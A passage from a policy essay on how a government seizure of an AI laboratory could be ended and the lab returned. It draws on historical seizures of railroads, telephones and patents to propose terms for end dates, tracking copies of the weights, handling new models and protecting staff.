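Meanwhile the laboratory's rivals would keep improving their models. Within a year, jhallard warns, a model the government seized could be worse than what skilled hobbyists can run on their own machines. If the government returned the original weights after two years, they would be too outdated to be worth much.

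The phrase "as good repair" would therefore need a new meaning. The government cannot promise to keep a laboratory's place among its competitors, because that depends partly on what the competitors do. It could promise to spend as much on research as the company had planned. But the railroads' dispute over maintenance showed that spending can be a poor measure of condition, and it would be an even worse measure for a laboratory whose best researchers had left.

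### Writing a return clause

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the law or contract authorizing the seizure had dealt with them in advance. Past seizures suggest what terms to include.

The clause would need an end date, or an event that clearly ends government control. The safest choice is a calendar date, like the one that ended federal control of the telephones in 1919. The railroads' deadline depended on a peace treaty and never took effect, and the 60-day limit of 1943 allowed officials to delay.

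A second part of the clause should require a record of every copy of the weights from the first day of the seizure and specify who may use them. The lack of an inventory in 1917 made the railroads' later claims hard to judge. When the seizure ends, the government could delete its copies or keep some under a license. The German chemical patents offer a partial model, since the American firms that used them paid royalties. A license for a current AI model would also have to limit who could see the weights, whereas patents are public. Outside inspectors could check the government's computers, but they could not prove that no copy remained elsewhere.

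Deciding what to do with models trained during the seizure would be harder, because the government would have paid for them while using the company's methods. The U.S. Congress faced a similar problem with improvements to the railroads. The 1918 law let the president order a company to make improvements, lend it the money and charge interest. A company that thought an improvement had caused it a loss could take the claim to referees. But the law left a later Congress to decide what to do with equipment that the government had bought itself.

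The railroads resented the cars assigned to them, so a laboratory should be free to refuse a new model, especially one the government had trained for military work. If it refused, the government could keep the model but should pay for the company's methods. If the laboratory wanted the model, an arbitrator could set the price. Musser notes that the Supreme Court accepted arbitration as a first step in valuing Monsanto's secrets. The clause would also have to cover a model that contains classified information, which the company might not be allowed to sell.

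Staff would need to know who employed them, whether they could quit, and what would happen to their jobs and shares after the seizure ended. The miners of 1946 did not learn that they counted as government employees until the Supreme Court upheld fines against their union. The Power Jets case suggests that researchers also care about the work itself. Promising that they could continue their projects might keep more of them than guaranteeing their pay, but the government might have seized the laboratory to change those projects.

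New terms of employment could also outlast the seizure, as they did on the railroads. A return clause could make each new term expire on a set date unless the company and its staff agreed to keep it.

### An emergency with no armistice

The end date of a seizure might be the hardest part to write. Most of the old seizures took place during wars, and people could see when the fighting had stopped. If a government seized a laboratory because its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger would not end on any particular day. Other laboratories would probably learn to build similar models, so the reasons for control might grow stronger with time. Each year, officials could argue in good faith that it was too early to give the laboratory back.

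Congress could set a date on which government control ends unless Congress votes to extend it. Officials would then have to justify keeping the laboratory, instead of the owners having to prove that the danger had passed. The government could still regulate the laboratory after returning it, as it did with the railroads.

Expiry dates limit government control only if renewal is a real decision. British ministers had to renew their authority over the railways every week from 1914, but they were renewing their own power, and control lasted seven years. Congress has routinely renewed most of the Defense Production Act but let the requisition power lapse, which suggests that legislators can end a power they no longer want if the law requires them to decide whether to renew it. The government's recent share purchases, which Klaassen criticizes for having no exit strategy, don't require any such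 decision.

Congress could make renewal a serious choice by making it more expensive. It could pay rent for the first year, allow one renewal, and then require the government either to return the laboratory or to buy it at its sale value. The law would have to base that value on a date before the seizure, adjusted for later changes in the market. Otherwise, the government could lower the price by running the laboratory badly. A $600 billion purchase would force Congress to debate permanent ownership openly.

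A fixed date for returning a laboratory might lead its researchers to put off ambitious work until the officials had gone, just as long-term planning stopped on the railroads in 1919. The delay would matter little if the government wanted only to secure the weights or stop a dangerous training run. If it wanted a better model, a deadline early enough to protect the owners might not leave time to build one.
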